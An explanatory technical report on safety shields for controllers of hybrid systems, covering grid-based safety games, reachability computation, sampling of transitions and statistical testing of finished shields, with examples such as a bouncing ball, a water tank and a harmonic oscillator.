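| [0.5, 1) | [1.5, 2.4) | [−0.9, 0), too low | on |
| [1, 1.5) | [2.0, 2.9) | [−0.4, 0.5), possibly too low | on |
| [1.5, 2) | [2.5, 3.4), possibly too high | [0.1, 1.0) | off |
| [2, 2.5) | [3.0, 3.9), too high | [0.6, 1.5) | off |
| [2.5, 3) | [3.5, 4.4), too high | [1.1, 2.0) | off |

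Every cell has an action that keeps the level within the limits, so the first round removes no cells and all six are safe. The only permitted action is "on" in cells below 1.5 and "off" in cells from 1.5 upwards.

The tank is controllable. At a level of 1.1 the controller can safely choose "on", and at 1.9 it can safely choose "off". But the coarse grid puts both levels in the same cell, and no single action is safe for both.

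A grid with smaller cells can fail where a coarser one works, because the position of the cells matters too. Two cells of width 1.5 are enough for the tank, since their common boundary falls exactly at 1.5. Five cells of width 0.6 fail, because the middle one runs from 1.2 to 1.8 and has no safe action, and the other four can all lead to it. The reliable way to refine a grid is to split the existing cells, for example by halving every width. With exact transitions, splitting never loses a shield, because each small cell can reuse the action of the large cell it came from, and its states can't reach anything new.

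A shield is the most permissive one only for its grid, and a different grid may permit more. In the continuous tank system, "on" is safe at every level below 1.6 and "off" at every level from 1.4 upwards, so the controller could choose either between 1.4 and 1.6. The six-cell shield always forbids one of them. A shield with fifteen cells of width 0.2 allows both throughout that range, because one of its cells covers exactly the levels from 1.4 to 1.6.

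### An orbit that never hits the obstacle

In Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, the system is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring without friction. Its state (*x*, *y*) obeys

*x*′ = *y* and *y*′ = −*x*,

so it moves clockwise around the origin in a circle and always stays at the same distance. The control period is 1.2 seconds, in which the state turns through 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees. There is only one action, and it has no effect. A disc-shaped obstacle sits at the centre. A state that starts outside the disc can never enter it, so the only possible strategy is safe.

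The grid covers *x* and *y* from −2 to 2 with 16 cells of width 1. Suppose the disc-shaped obstacle lies within the four central cells. Each contains part of it, so all four are unsafe from the start. The state (1, 0) belongs to a cell next to them and moves to about (0.36, −0.93), which is in a central cell. The first round therefore removes its cell and, by similar steps, the other seven cells that share a side with the central block. The state (1, 1) belongs to a corner cell and moves to about (1.29, −0.57), which is in one of the eight cells just removed. The second round removes the four corner cells, so no safe cells remain.

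No real trajectory follows this path into the obstacle. One state moves from the corner cell to the cell beside the centre, a different state in that cell moves to a central cell, and a third state in the central cell is inside the disc. The game tracks only which cell the system is in, so after each move the environment can continue from any state in that cell, including one closer to the centre than the state the system actually reached.

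Brorholt and colleagues remark that finer grids could still work here, since safety counts only at the decision points. With this control period, however, no grid of square cells with a corner at the origin can work, however fine it is. The point of a cell nearest to the origin is one of its corners. In one step, this corner turns through 1.2 radians and lands, at the same distance, strictly inside another cell, because a turn of 1.2 radians never carries a corner of such a grid onto a grid line. The new cell must have a corner that is closer to the origin. Repeating the argument gives a chain of cells with ever closer corners, and since there are finitely many cells, it ends at the obstacle. Smaller cells make the chain longer but can't break it. (The argument covers every cell that comes within a distance of 2 of the origin. States farther out leave the grid.)

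The tank's controller can push the level back towards the middle, which makes up for the grid's imprecision once the cells are small enough. The oscillator has no such control, so these errors accumulate. A change of coordinates helps by making the distance from the centre a dimension of the grid.

### How to read an empty result

If the iteration leaves no safe cells, or leaves some but the system does not start in one, either the grid is too coarse or no safe strategy exists from the starting state. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements, if possible, when no safe action exists, but it makes sense to first rule out that the grid is too coarse.

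The experiments of the Aalborg group contain several false alarms:

- In the cart-pole problem, a cart must balance a pole by pushing left or right every 0.02 seconds. A grid of 20 × 20 cells for the pole's angle and angular velocity left no safe cells, while a grid of 30 × 30 gave a shield in about half a second.
- For a car that follows another without hitting it, a grid of 190,000 cells made the starting state unsafe. Halving the width, which gave 1.5 million cells, produced a shield.
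- The oil pump's starting state was unsafe at a width of 0.2 and safe at 0.1.

Loose transitions can have the same effect as large cells. For the bouncing ball, the 2023 paper also used JuliaReach, a tool that computes sets guaranteed to contain all reachable states. With a time step of 0.002 seconds, these sets were so large that the starting state counted as unsafe. Reducing the time step to 0.001 seconds on the same grid produced a shield after 41 hours of computing.

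Missed transitions can also produce a shield on a grid that is too coarse for one. Brorholt and colleagues used simulation to find the transitions for a voltage converter whose output must stay within half a volt of 15 volts. With a cell width of 0.05 and two sample points per dimension, they obtained a shield that passed its simulated tests. With three or four points, the starting state was classified as unsafe, because the extra points revealed transitions that the smaller sample had missed, and adding transitions can only remove safe cells. At a width of 0.02, all three sample sizes gave a shield.

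An empty result is sometimes correct because no shield exists. For example, worst-case rain can always make the storm water pond that Claude modelled overflow, so no refinement of the grid will produce a shield. Comparing the heaviest inflow with what the outlet can drain shows this at once, and can avoid days of computing on finer grids.

For some systems, a sufficiently fine grid can settle the question. Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, considers systems that move in discrete steps and in which a disturbance of size at most δ shifts each new state. Choose two sizes, δ₁ < δ₂. Liu proves that a computer can always establish one of two things: a controller exists for disturbances up to δ₁, and the method constructs it, or no controller exists for disturbances up to δ₂. The gap between the two sizes can be as small as the user likes. The grid is fine enough if

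δ₁ + *L*(η + μ) + η + ε ≤ δ₂,

where η is the cell width, μ is the spacing between the actions considered, and ε is the error in the computed successor sets. *L* limits how fast states can move apart: two states at distance *d* that take the same action must be at most *Ld* apart after the step. The edges of the safe set add a further condition, which the tank meets if its limits fall on cell boundaries.

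For the tank, "on" and "off" change the level by 1.2 with a disturbance of up to 0.2, so δ₁ = 0.2. Two levels stay the same distance apart under the same action, so *L* = 1. The two actions are fixed and the successor sets are exact, so μ and ε are zero. Switching at 1.5 keeps the tank safe for disturbances up to 0.3, so δ₂ can be 0.3. The inequality becomes 0.2 + 2η ≤ 0.3, so cells of width 0.05 are guaranteed to give a shield. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, so a coarser grid may still work, as cells of width 0.5 did for the tank.

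Liu's theorem does not settle the case of the oscillator. The oscillator is safe without disturbances, but even the smallest disturbance eventually drives the state into the obstacle if it always pushes inwards. For every δ₂ above zero, the correct answer is therefore that no controller exists, but we cannot infer from this whether the undisturbed system is safe.

Reaching a conclusive answer can also take a lot of computation. Liu planned a path around obstacles for a vehicle with three state variables. Without disturbances, cells of width 0.2 gave 12,880 states and 3 million transitions, and solving the control problem took 8.6 seconds. Allowing for disturbances of 0.05, with cells of width 0.05, gave 782,691 states and 1.7 billion transitions. Building that model took 39 minutes, and solving the problem took another 38. The resulting controller failed in a simulation with disturbances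 of 0.15, three times what the design allowed for.

The theorem doesn't cover many hybrid systems, because a jump can break the condition on *L*. If only one of two balls bounces before the period ends, they will be moving in opposite directions at the end, however close together they started, so no finite *L* exists. For such a system, even on a very fine grid, an empty result doesn't prove that control is impossible. Proving that requires a separate argument, like the one from the ball's energy.

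## Working out which cells an action can reach

Solving the safety game requires the set Post(*C*, *a*) for every cell *C* and action *a*. A grid of 3.6 million cells with two actions has 7.2 million such sets, and each has to account for infinitely many starting states. Finding these sets is the hardest part of building a shield for a hybrid system.

For some models, simple arithmetic is enough to work out which cells an action can reach. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022), the thesis that preceded the Aalborg group's papers, starts with a game in which a player must walk a distance of 1 before a clock reaches 1. A slow step covers 0.10 and takes 0.12, and each number can be off by up to 0.04. If distance and time both start between 0 and 0.02, then after a slow step the distance is between 0.06 and 0.16 and the time between 0.08 and 0.18. With cells of width 0.02, the step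 can reach 25 cells. The thesis computes the whole shield for this game from such sums.

### Why no exact method works in general

The bouncing ball is already much harder. If the player does not hit it, the ball can get from *C* to *C*′ in one control period *P* if some state (*p*, *v*) in *C* satisfies one of two conditions:

- *F*((*p*, *v*), *P*) lies in *C*′.
- For some β between 0.85 and 0.97, some time *t*′ ≤ *P* and some velocity *v*′, *F*((*p*, *v*), *t*′) = (0, *v*′) and *F*((0, −β*v*′), *P* − *t*′) lies in *C*′.

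The first condition covers a ball that stays in the air. The second covers a ball that lands after *t*′ seconds at velocity *v*′, bounces with a fraction β of its speed and flies for the rest of the period. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) give this formula and assume at most one bounce per period.

The formula uses only addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. Alfred Tarski published a procedure in 1948 that decides every formula of this kind, but the computing time can grow doubly exponentially. Brorholt tried to turn the formula into a direct test on the edges of the two cells. This worked for a ball in free flight but not for one that might bounce, where the mathematics program Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

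Sines and cosines in the equations of motion can make the problem undecidable, and so can jumps, even when the motion between them is simple. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies systems whose variables change at rates within fixed limits, such as a water level that falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second when a valve is open. An algorithm can decide what such a system can reach if the model resets a variable whenever its rate limits change and never compares two variables with different limits. Without the reset, the problem becomes undecidable even for a system of ordinary clocks plus one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. The proof shows that such systems can imitate a simple computer with two counters, so a general reachability algorithm could determine whether any program ever stops, which is impossible.

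A shield looks only one control period ahead, but this time limit does not always make reachability decidable. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) proves that, for systems with constant rate limits, the time-limited problem is decidable if no variable ever decreases but undecidable if variables can both rise and fall. A time limit does not limit the number of jumps, so a whole computation of the two-counter machine can fit into a fixed period. The ball's formula avoids this by allowing only one bounce.

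Although the general problem is undecidable, a particular system may still have an exact answer or a useful approximate one. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) shows that formulas with sines, exponentials and differential equations become decidable if every variable has bounds and the user accepts a numerical error δ, which can be as small as desired. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies this to hybrid systems. The answer is either that the system cannot reach the target, or that it could if the conditions were loosened by δ. This error can add a transition but never remove one, so it can't make a shield unsafe. The method still takes a lot of computation, because a shield needs millions of answers and, with sines and exponentials, the problem is NP-complete even for formulas that only state that suitable values exist.

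Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, avoid the numerical error by requiring strict inequalities in the claims to be proved, so that a true claim stays true under any sufficiently small change. For example, a controller may test whether a value is less than 0.1 from its target but not whether it equals the target, which no real sensor could establish. They prove that every true reachability claim of this form has a proof in their logic, with no limit on time or on the number of jumps. This guarantee does not cover the claims a shield mostly needs, which are that an action can't reach a certain cell.

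### Enclosing every possible outcome

Set-based reachability gives up exactness but keeps the proof. Instead of following one state, the computer follows a set that is certain to contain all possible states:

1. It starts with the whole cell and computes a set that contains every state the system can pass through during a short time step.
2. It moves this set forward one step at a time. Where the true set has an awkward shape, it uses a larger and simpler one.
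3. If part of the set meets the condition for a jump, it applies the jump to that part, with every possible random outcome, and follows the result too.
4. At the end of the control period, it lists every cell that the final sets touch.

The list includes every cell that the system can reach, and may include some that it cannot. The soundness theorem therefore applies to the resulting shield.

JuliaReach, the tool that the Aalborg group used for comparison, works this way. In *JuliaReach*, Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2019) describe two packages, one with the reachability algorithms and one for calculating with convex sets. The second can delay a set operation until its result is needed, which makes large systems more manageable.

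A longer time step can make the computed outcome much larger, because each set covers everything that happens during a whole step. A ball at 10 m/s moves 2 centimetres in 0.002 seconds, which adds two cells of height to the outcome on a grid with cells of width 0.01. This helps explain why the ball's starting state counted as unsafe with a step of 0.002 seconds. A step of 0.001 seconds halves the excess but requires 100 steps per control period for every cell and action.

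Another way to enclose the outcomes is to simulate a single run and calculate how far its neighbours can stray from it. *Control Synthesis of Nonlinear Sampled Switched Systems using Euler's Method* (2017) does this for systems whose controller picks one of several modes at fixed intervals. In mode *j* the state obeys *x*′ = *f*ⱼ(*x*), and there must be a constant λⱼ such that

⟨*f*ⱼ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*y*), *x* − *y*⟩ ≤ λⱼ‖*x* − *y*‖² for all states *x* and *y*.

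Two runs that start at distance *d* are then at most *d*·exp(λⱼ*t*) apart after *t* seconds. If λⱼ is negative, they move closer together. A ball around the simulated run with this radius, plus an allowance for numerical error, contains every run from the cell. Larsen and others used this type of method for continuous systems in UPPAAL before the Aalborg group switched to sampling.

This method works well for the tank from the previous section because two levels stay the same distance apart under the same action. From 1.75, the middle of the cell [1.5, 2), "on" leads to a level between 2.75 and 3.15. Every other level in the cell is within 0.25 of the middle, so the outcomes lie between 2.5 and 3.4, which is the exact range. The calculation requires motion without jumps, for the same reason as Liu's theorem.

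### Sampling each cell

The Aalborg method doesn't enclose anything. Brorholt calls it the "barbaric" method, a term that goes back to the computer scientist Oded Maler. For a cell *C* and an action *a* in *k* dimensions, it works as follows:

1. Place *n* evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which gives *n*ᵏ points in total.
2. Apply the action at one of the points.
3. Simulate the system until the controller's next decision.
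4. Record the cell in which the run ends.
5. Do the same for every other point, and run each point *m* times if the outcome is random.

The method uses the recorded cells in place of Post(*C*, *a*). In UPPAAL Coshy, the 2025 tool, the first point in dimension *i* lies on the cell's lower edge and the spacing is γᵢ/(*n* − 1), where γᵢ is the cell's width. The last point would fall on the upper edge, which belongs to the next cell, so the tool moves it slightly inwards. With *n* = 1, the only point is the lower corner.

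Every recorded transition comes from a simulated run, so all of them are real if the simulator is accurate. Other transitions may be missing, which makes the result an underapproximation, and the soundness proof then fails at its third step.

For example, one of the ball's cells covers heights from 1.04 to 1.06 metres and velocities from −10.00 to −9.98 m/s. If every bounce loses the maximum of 15% and the player does not hit the ball, some balls from this cell land just before the period ends and others are still falling. Together they can reach four cells, two with falling balls and two with rising ones. With *n* = 2, the simulations start at the four corners and reach only three of these cells. They miss the one for balls rising at 9.32 to 9.34 m/s, which start a little higher than the lower corners and land at the last moment. With *n* = 3, the simulations still miss this cell because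 the middle points are too high to land in time. With *n* = 4, they reach it. The omission is unlikely to matter in this case, since the missing balls are faster than the recorded ones and easier to keep bouncing.

In the tank, a missing transition is dangerous. With cells of width 1, the previous section found that no shield exists. Sampling only the lower corner of each cell, with the full range of random outcomes, gives a different result:

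| Cell | Sampled level | After "on" | After "off" | Sampled shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 to 1.4 | −1.4 to −1.0, too low | on |
| [1, 2) | 1 | 2.0 to 2.4 | −0.4 to 0, too low | on |
| [2, 3) | 2 | 3.0 to 3.4, too high | 0.6 to 1.0 | off |

Every cell appears to have a safe action, so the computation returns a shield. But at a level of 1.9, this shield allows only "on", which raises the level to between 2.9 and 3.3. If all rises between 1.0 and 1.4 are equally likely, the tank overflows three times out of four. A second sample near the top of the middle cell reveals the overflow, and the computation then correctly finds no shield.

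Even on a grid that has a shield, sampling one point per cell is not enough. With cells of width 0.5, sampling the lower corner of [1.5, 2) gives a highest level of 2.9 after "on", so the sampled shield permits both actions there, but "on" can cause an overflow from any level above 1.6.

### Random outcomes

The two versions of the method treat randomness differently. In the 2023 version, Brorholt and colleagues sampled it systematically. Each random quantity can be treated as an additional dimension, so *r* random quantities raise the number of simulations per cell and action from *n*ᵏ to *n*ᵏ⁺ʳ. If the engineer knows which random value is worst, the method can simulate only that value instead. For the ball, they used the bounce that loses the most speed.

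Choosing a worst value requires judgement. Losing more energy generally brings the ball closer to stopping, but the player can act only every tenth of a second. Brorholt found that the boundary of the ball's safe region looks like a staircase and suggests that the timing of the decisions may be the cause. A ball with slightly less energy could therefore be in a better position at the next decision. If the chosen value isn't always the worst, the simulations leave out transitions that matter.

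UPPAAL Coshy draws random outcomes from the model's distributions instead of sampling systematically. The researchers had prepared the systematic sampling by hand for each model, and Brorholt and colleagues (2025) found it difficult to detect automatically where a UPPAAL model behaves randomly. Random draws work for any model, even one with unbounded disturbances, but they can miss extreme cases. The user sets *m* to make this less likely.

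In the earlier ball example, a few draws miss most of the reachable cells. When the loss per bounce varies between 3% and 15%, the balls that land can end the period rising at 9.3 to 10.65 m/s, a range that covers 68 cells. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 1, only three of the nine simulations include a bounce, so they find at most three of those cells. If the losses are spread evenly, the chance that all three draws miss the slowest tenth of the range is 0.9³, or about 73%. The slow balls matter most for safety because they spend the least time above four metres, where the player can hit them.

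Brorholt and colleagues nevertheless used *m* = 1 for the ball, which they describe as having little randomness, and none of their simulated games with the finished shield failed. This result offers only limited reassurance, because test games draw from the same distribution and also tend to miss the extremes.

The researchers chose *m* = 20 for a voltage converter with much more random variation. Computing its shield took 1,430 seconds for 136,800 cells, about 70 times as long per cell as the ball's shield, which took 218 seconds for 1.43 million cells. The researchers think the tool could handle many sources of randomness systematically in future.

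### What the experiments found

To measure how many transitions the sampling misses, Brorholt and colleagues (2023) picked 100 million random states of the ball, took a random action in each and checked whether the computed list contained the cell where the ball ended up. With *n* = 3 and cells no wider than 1, the list contained that cell in more than 99% of cases. Smaller cells improved the accuracy further, but adding sample points improved it more.

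An accuracy of 99% would be poor if every miss were dangerous, because a two-minute game has 1,200 decisions and a 1% error rate would put the ball in an unlisted cell about 12 times per game. The researchers tested how these errors affect the shields by letting an agent choose actions at random under each shield for a million games. Random play tests a shield harder than play by a trained agent, which has already learned to avoid danger.

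| Cell width | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | sampling, *n* = 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | sampling, *n* = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | sampling, *n* = 16 | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | sampling, *n* = 2 | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | sampling, *n* = 4 | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | sampling, *n* = 16 | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
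| 0.01 | JuliaReach, step 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | starting state counts as unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, step 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | safe by proof |

The unsafe run at width 0.02 with *n* = 2 confirms that missing transitions can cause real failures. The tests showed no failures after either adding two points per dimension or halving the cell width.

At width 0.01, sampling with *n* = 4 took 0.16 milliseconds per cell and action, while the JuliaReach run that succeeded took 20, making sampling about 130 times as fast. The ball is a favourable case for JuliaReach, because its motion between bounces is linear and set-based methods are much slower on nonlinear systems. Sampling also slows down on larger systems, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the oil pump, the model with the most dimensions, raising *n* from 2 to 4 increased the time from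 32 minutes to 5 hours 23 minutes.

At width 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy exists, while sampling with 4, 8 and 16 points per dimension found a shield each time. JuliaReach's sets were probably too large, but the table alone can't rule out that all three samples missed the same transitions.

That explanation does apply to the voltage converter at a width of 0.05, where two points per dimension gave a shield and three did not, as the previous section described. The three points include the earlier two, so the larger sample keeps the old transitions and adds new ones. The smaller sample gave a shield only because it missed those new transitions.

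The shield could still pass its tests because the game is harsher than the real converter, as it was for the oscillator. A transition can therefore lose the game without causing a failure in practice. The shields for cells of width 0.02 and 0.01 suggest that the converter is controllable and that cells of width 0.05 are too coarse to prove it. If a shield disappears when *n* increases, it makes sense to refine the grid rather than go back to fewer points.

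However, increasing *n* by one does not always add transitions. For example, four points per dimension leave out the middle point that three points include. The new sample keeps every earlier point only if the new *n* − 1 is a multiple of the old *n* − 1, as when *n* goes from 2 to 4 or from 3 to 5.

### When a missed transition matters

Brorholt and colleagues say that sampling works well in practice because more points can make it as accurate as needed and because a game on cells often tolerates small errors. A cell that the simulations miss usually borders one they find, and neighbouring cells mostly have the same status. A miss changes the shield only if the missed cell is unsafe and all the recorded ones are safe, which happens mainly along the edge of the safe region.

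In the thesis, Brorholt computed the ball's shield twice on a grid of 520,000 cells, using 16 points per cell in one run and 256 in the other. The two shields differed in 88 cells, or 0.02%, and the one with more points was stricter. He adds that dividing the states into cells already exaggerates what the system can do, which "might hopefully correct for" a few missed transitions. This is plausible, but nobody has proved a limit on how many missed transitions it can correct for.

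Comparing the two methods gives stronger evidence for the ball. For the same grid, the exact shield permits at least as much as a shield from enclosing sets and at most as much as a shield from sampling. At width 0.01 the two shields largely agree, with JuliaReach's slightly stricter, so any sampling errors must be in the small area where they differ. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) computes both limits from the start by learning an inner and an outer bound on the possible next states from data. A cell that lies entirely within the inner bound counts as reachable, and a cell that the outer bound doesn't touch counts as unreachable.

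The argument about neighbouring cells fails when a small set of states behaves very differently from the states around it. Suppose a machine jumps to an error location if it starts a period with its arm in a strip 0.03 wide. In a cell of width 0.1 with *n* = 3, the points are 0.05 apart, so the strip can fit between two of them. If it does, every simulation ends in a safe cell, however many times it is repeated. Halving the cell width reduces the spacing to 0.025, so at least one point must fall in the strip, but an engineer who doesn't know about the strip has no reason to do this.

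Rare jumps cause the same problem when outcomes are random. Suppose a valve jams in one control period out of 1,000. With two dimensions, *n* = 3 and *m* = 20, the tool runs 180 simulations per cell and action, and the chance that none includes a jam is 0.999¹⁸⁰, or about 84%. The shield would then account for the jam in some cells but not in most, even though a controller that makes ten decisions a second would encounter a jam every 100 seconds on average. Systematic sampling avoids this by simulating the jam from every point, if the engineer has listed it as a possible outcome.

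## What the guarantee says and how to test a finished shield

The strength of a shield's safety guarantee depends on how the engineer found its transitions. Computing sets that enclose all reachable states gives a proof of safety. Sampling can miss transitions, so a shield built from samples needs test evidence to support a claim of safety.

### Proof and statistical evidence

Two shields for the bouncing ball, both on the grid of 3.6 million cells, illustrate the difference. Brorholt and colleagues computed one with JuliaReach in 41 hours. It supports the claim that a ball in the model never comes to rest if it starts in a safe cell, whichever permitted actions the player chooses and however it bounces.

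The other shield took 19 minutes to compute, with four sample points per dimension, and passed a million test games. This result supports a weaker claim, that with 99% confidence the ball comes to rest in at most 5.3 games per million. The claim applies to games that are as long as the test games, start in the same way and have a player who picks at random among the permitted actions.

| | Enclosing sets | Sampling, followed by a test |
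|---|---|---|
| Claim | Failure is impossible | The chance of failure in one run is below a bound, at a stated confidence |
| Controllers covered | All that obey the shield | The one in the test |
| Length of a run | Unlimited | The length tested |
| Starting states | Every state in a safe cell | Those that the test draws |
| Random outcomes | All possible ones, however likely | As likely as in the model |

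To use JuliaReach, the researchers removed the probabilities from the model and let the environment choose any possible outcome. The proof therefore still holds if every bounce loses the full 15% of the ball's speed. The test result does not apply to that case, because it depends on how often the model samples such bounces.

General descriptions of shielding often use the stronger wording. *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt*, by the lead author on both Aalborg papers, states that an agent trained under a shield can find a "verifiably correct policy". That wording fits the JuliaReach shield. The 2023 paper is more exact about sampled shields, for which it concedes that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach".

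### The assumptions behind both claims

Even the proof depends on several conditions outside the game:

- **The model.** It must include everything the real system can do that matters for safety.
- **The starting state.** It must lie in a safe cell, because the shield has no safe action to offer anywhere else. Könighofer and colleagues advise defining a fallback for a system that ends up outside the safe states, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. A fallback may limit the damage, but the guarantee no longer applies.
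- **The edge of the grid.** If the engineer counts leaving the grid as safe, as in the 2025 version of the ball, a separate argument has to show that this is harmless.
- **The state reading.** The shield must look up the right cell. With cells of width 0.02, an error of 2 centimetres in the ball's height always selects a wrong one.
- **The software.** The reachability tool or simulator, the program that solves the game and the code that applies the shield must all work correctly.

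Software errors occur in practice. In the instructions for repeating the 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues warn that version 10 of UPPAAL Stratego has a bug related to the cruise-control example, but they don't say whether it could affect safety results. The final release of version 11 has a different bug, so users have to install both version 10 and a preliminary release of version 11.

For sampled shields, Brorholt and colleagues assume in the 2025 paper that the simulator is "numerically sound". Testing may not reveal a violation of this assumption, because developers usually build and test the shield with the same simulator. If a fault in the simulator meant that the ball never lost more than 10% of its speed in a bounce, both the shield and its test would leave out the worst bounces.

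The 2025 tool also uses samples to decide which cells satisfy the safety property. An unsafe part of a cell can lie between the sample points, unless the property only excludes an error location.

### Estimating the chance of failure

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of failure by simulating a model many times and computing a confidence interval from the number of runs that fail. It does not have to store the state space, so it works for models that are too large to explore completely.

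The interval's reliability depends on the statistical method used to compute it. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence, whatever the true value is. A sound method with 99% confidence therefore gives an interval that misses the true value in at most 1% of repeated tests. In their survey of current tools, five of the eight that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs use a sound method by default.

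The Wald interval, the textbook method for estimating uncertainty in a failure rate, is unreliable when the rate is close to zero, as a shield's should be. It estimates the uncertainty from the variation among the results. If none of ten runs fails, there is no variation, and the interval shrinks to the single value zero, which wrongly suggests that the shield is perfectly safe.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is sound for every probability. The Okamoto bound is also sound, but much less precise when failures are rare. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 1.6% with the Okamoto bound and 0.053% with Clopper–Pearson.

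UPPAAL uses the Clopper–Pearson interval when the user fixes the number of runs in advance, as Brorholt and colleagues did in their 2025 test of the ball. If the user specifies a precision instead, UPPAAL checks the interval after each run and stops once it is narrow enough. This procedure is not sound because the results influence when the test ends.

### The bound after a test without failures

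When no run fails, the Clopper–Pearson bound has a short derivation. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *N* runs all succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

A two-sided 99% interval allows an error of 0.5% at each end. Its upper end is the largest *p* for which a clean test would still have a chance of at least 0.5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.005 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.005^(1/*N*).

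For large *N* this is about 5.3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.005 is about −5.3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate in the interval | Lowest probability of a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0053 | 99.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.00053 | 99.947% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000053 | 99.99947% |

A clean test means that a shield with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 0.5% chance of passing, which is not the same as a 99% probability that the shield is safe.

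The bound applies to a single run, and the risk it leaves open grows with use. If *M* further runs are independent, the bound allows at least one failure among them with probability 1 − 0.005^(*M*/*N*):

| Runs in use | After 10,000 clean test runs | After a million clean test runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053% | 0.00053% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.53% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 5.2% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 41% |

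These are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. But even after 10,000 runs without a failure, the risk could still be high enough that the next 10,000 would almost certainly include one. To bring the bound down to one failure per billion runs, an engineer would need about 5.3 billion runs without a failure.

The length of each run matters just as much. A million two-minute ball games amount to 3.8 years of play. For the voltage converter, the 2023 paper measures costs over 120 microseconds. If the safety tests used runs of the same length, a million of them covered only two minutes of operation. One minute of use would contain 500,000 such runs, and the bound would allow a failure probability of up to 93% for that minute. This calculation also assumes that each run starts afresh, whereas a real converter continues from the state it was already in.

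### Test results for the six models

The two Aalborg papers test shields for six models: the ball, the cruise control car that follows another car, the DC-DC voltage converter, the oil pump, the random walk game against the clock, and a water tank inspired by Alshiekh and colleagues' tank.

| Model | Paper | Shields tested | Runs per shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2023 | 8 | 1,000,000 | One shield failed |
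| Cruise control | 2023 | 3 | 1,000,000 | No failures |
| DC-DC converter | 2023 | 7 | 1,000,000 | No failures |
| Oil pump | 2023 | 3 | 1,000,000 | No failures |
| Bouncing ball | 2025 | 1 | 10,000 | No failures |
| DC-DC converter | 2025 | 1 | 10,000 | No failures |
| Random walk | 2025 | 1 | 10,000 | No failures |
| Water tank | 2025 | 1 | 10,000 | No failures |

The failed shield was the one for the ball, with a cell width of 0.02 and two sample points per dimension. One failure shows that a shield is unsafe, although it hardly changes the estimated failure rate. After one failure in a million runs, the upper end of the interval would be 7.4 per million instead of the 5.3 for no failures.

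Some of the percentages printed in the two preprints don't match the number of runs. For the ball, the 2023 paper gives a safety probability of at least 99.9999% after a million clean runs. The formula gives 99.9995%, which is the figure the paper prints for its other models. A bound of 99.9999% would take about 5.3 million clean runs, so the printed figure understates the possible failure rate by a factor of about five.

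The 2025 paper instead understates its guarantee. A table caption gives a safety probability of at least 99.47% for all four models, but the text reports 10,000 clean runs for each, which would give 99.947%. Either a 9 is missing or the caption refers to tests of 1,000 runs, for which 99.47% would be correct. UPPAAL's output for the ball, shown elsewhere in the paper, has the correct upper bound of 0.00053 on the probability of a violation.

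Testing many shields also weakens the overall confidence. The 2023 paper tests 21, and each test has up to a 0.5% chance of passing a shield whose failure rate is above the bound. For 21 independent tests, the chance that this happens at least once can reach 10%. Keeping this overall chance at 0.5% would raise the bound for each shield from 5.3 to 8.3 failures per million runs. The increase is small, but an engineer who keeps rebuilding a shield until one version passes should count the discarded versions as tests too.

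Passing a test also doesn't show that the sampling found all the transitions. The converter's shield on the coarse grid passed a million runs even though the sampling had missed some.

The water tank's shield may be provably safe, which is a stronger claim than its test supports. The tank has discrete states and fully deterministic behaviour, so if each cell contains exactly one state, simulating each action once per cell finds the only possible successor. The transitions are then complete, which proves the shield safe, and the test only checks the software.

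### Choosing the agent for the test

The random agent in the 2023 tests challenges the shield more than a trained agent would, and it has some chance of taking each permitted action in every state it visits. A trained agent usually takes the same action each time it returns to a state, so its runs can't reveal that another permitted action is dangerous. In a deterministic model with a fixed starting state, 10,000 runs with such an agent would all be identical.

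However, a random agent may rarely reach the states where the shield is most likely to be wrong. A random player hits the ball more often than necessary, and the hits add energy, so the ball is seldom close to the point where only a hit can save it. A trained player hits less often and lets the ball lose energy. Similarly, in the cruise control and oil pump models, the car should follow as closely as possible and the oil volume should stay low. In all three models, good performance brings the agent closer to the edge of the safe region, where missed transitions do the most harm.

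A trained agent is therefore a useful second test, especially if it is the one that will control the system. Brorholt and colleagues ran such a test on the ball in 2025, with an agent that needed about 35 hits per game. They had trained it under a compressed version of the shield, so the test also covered the compression. But they ran only 10,000 games, so the bound is a hundred times weaker than the one from the random tests.

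Neither paper uses an agent trained to cause failures. If a failure requires a specific choice between two actions at each of the first 30 decisions, a random agent has about a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it, so a million games would probably miss it. An agent rewarded for approaching the limit might learn the sequence and then cause the failure in every game. If that agent never causes a failure, that is useful evidence that the shield works, though the agent may just have learned badly.

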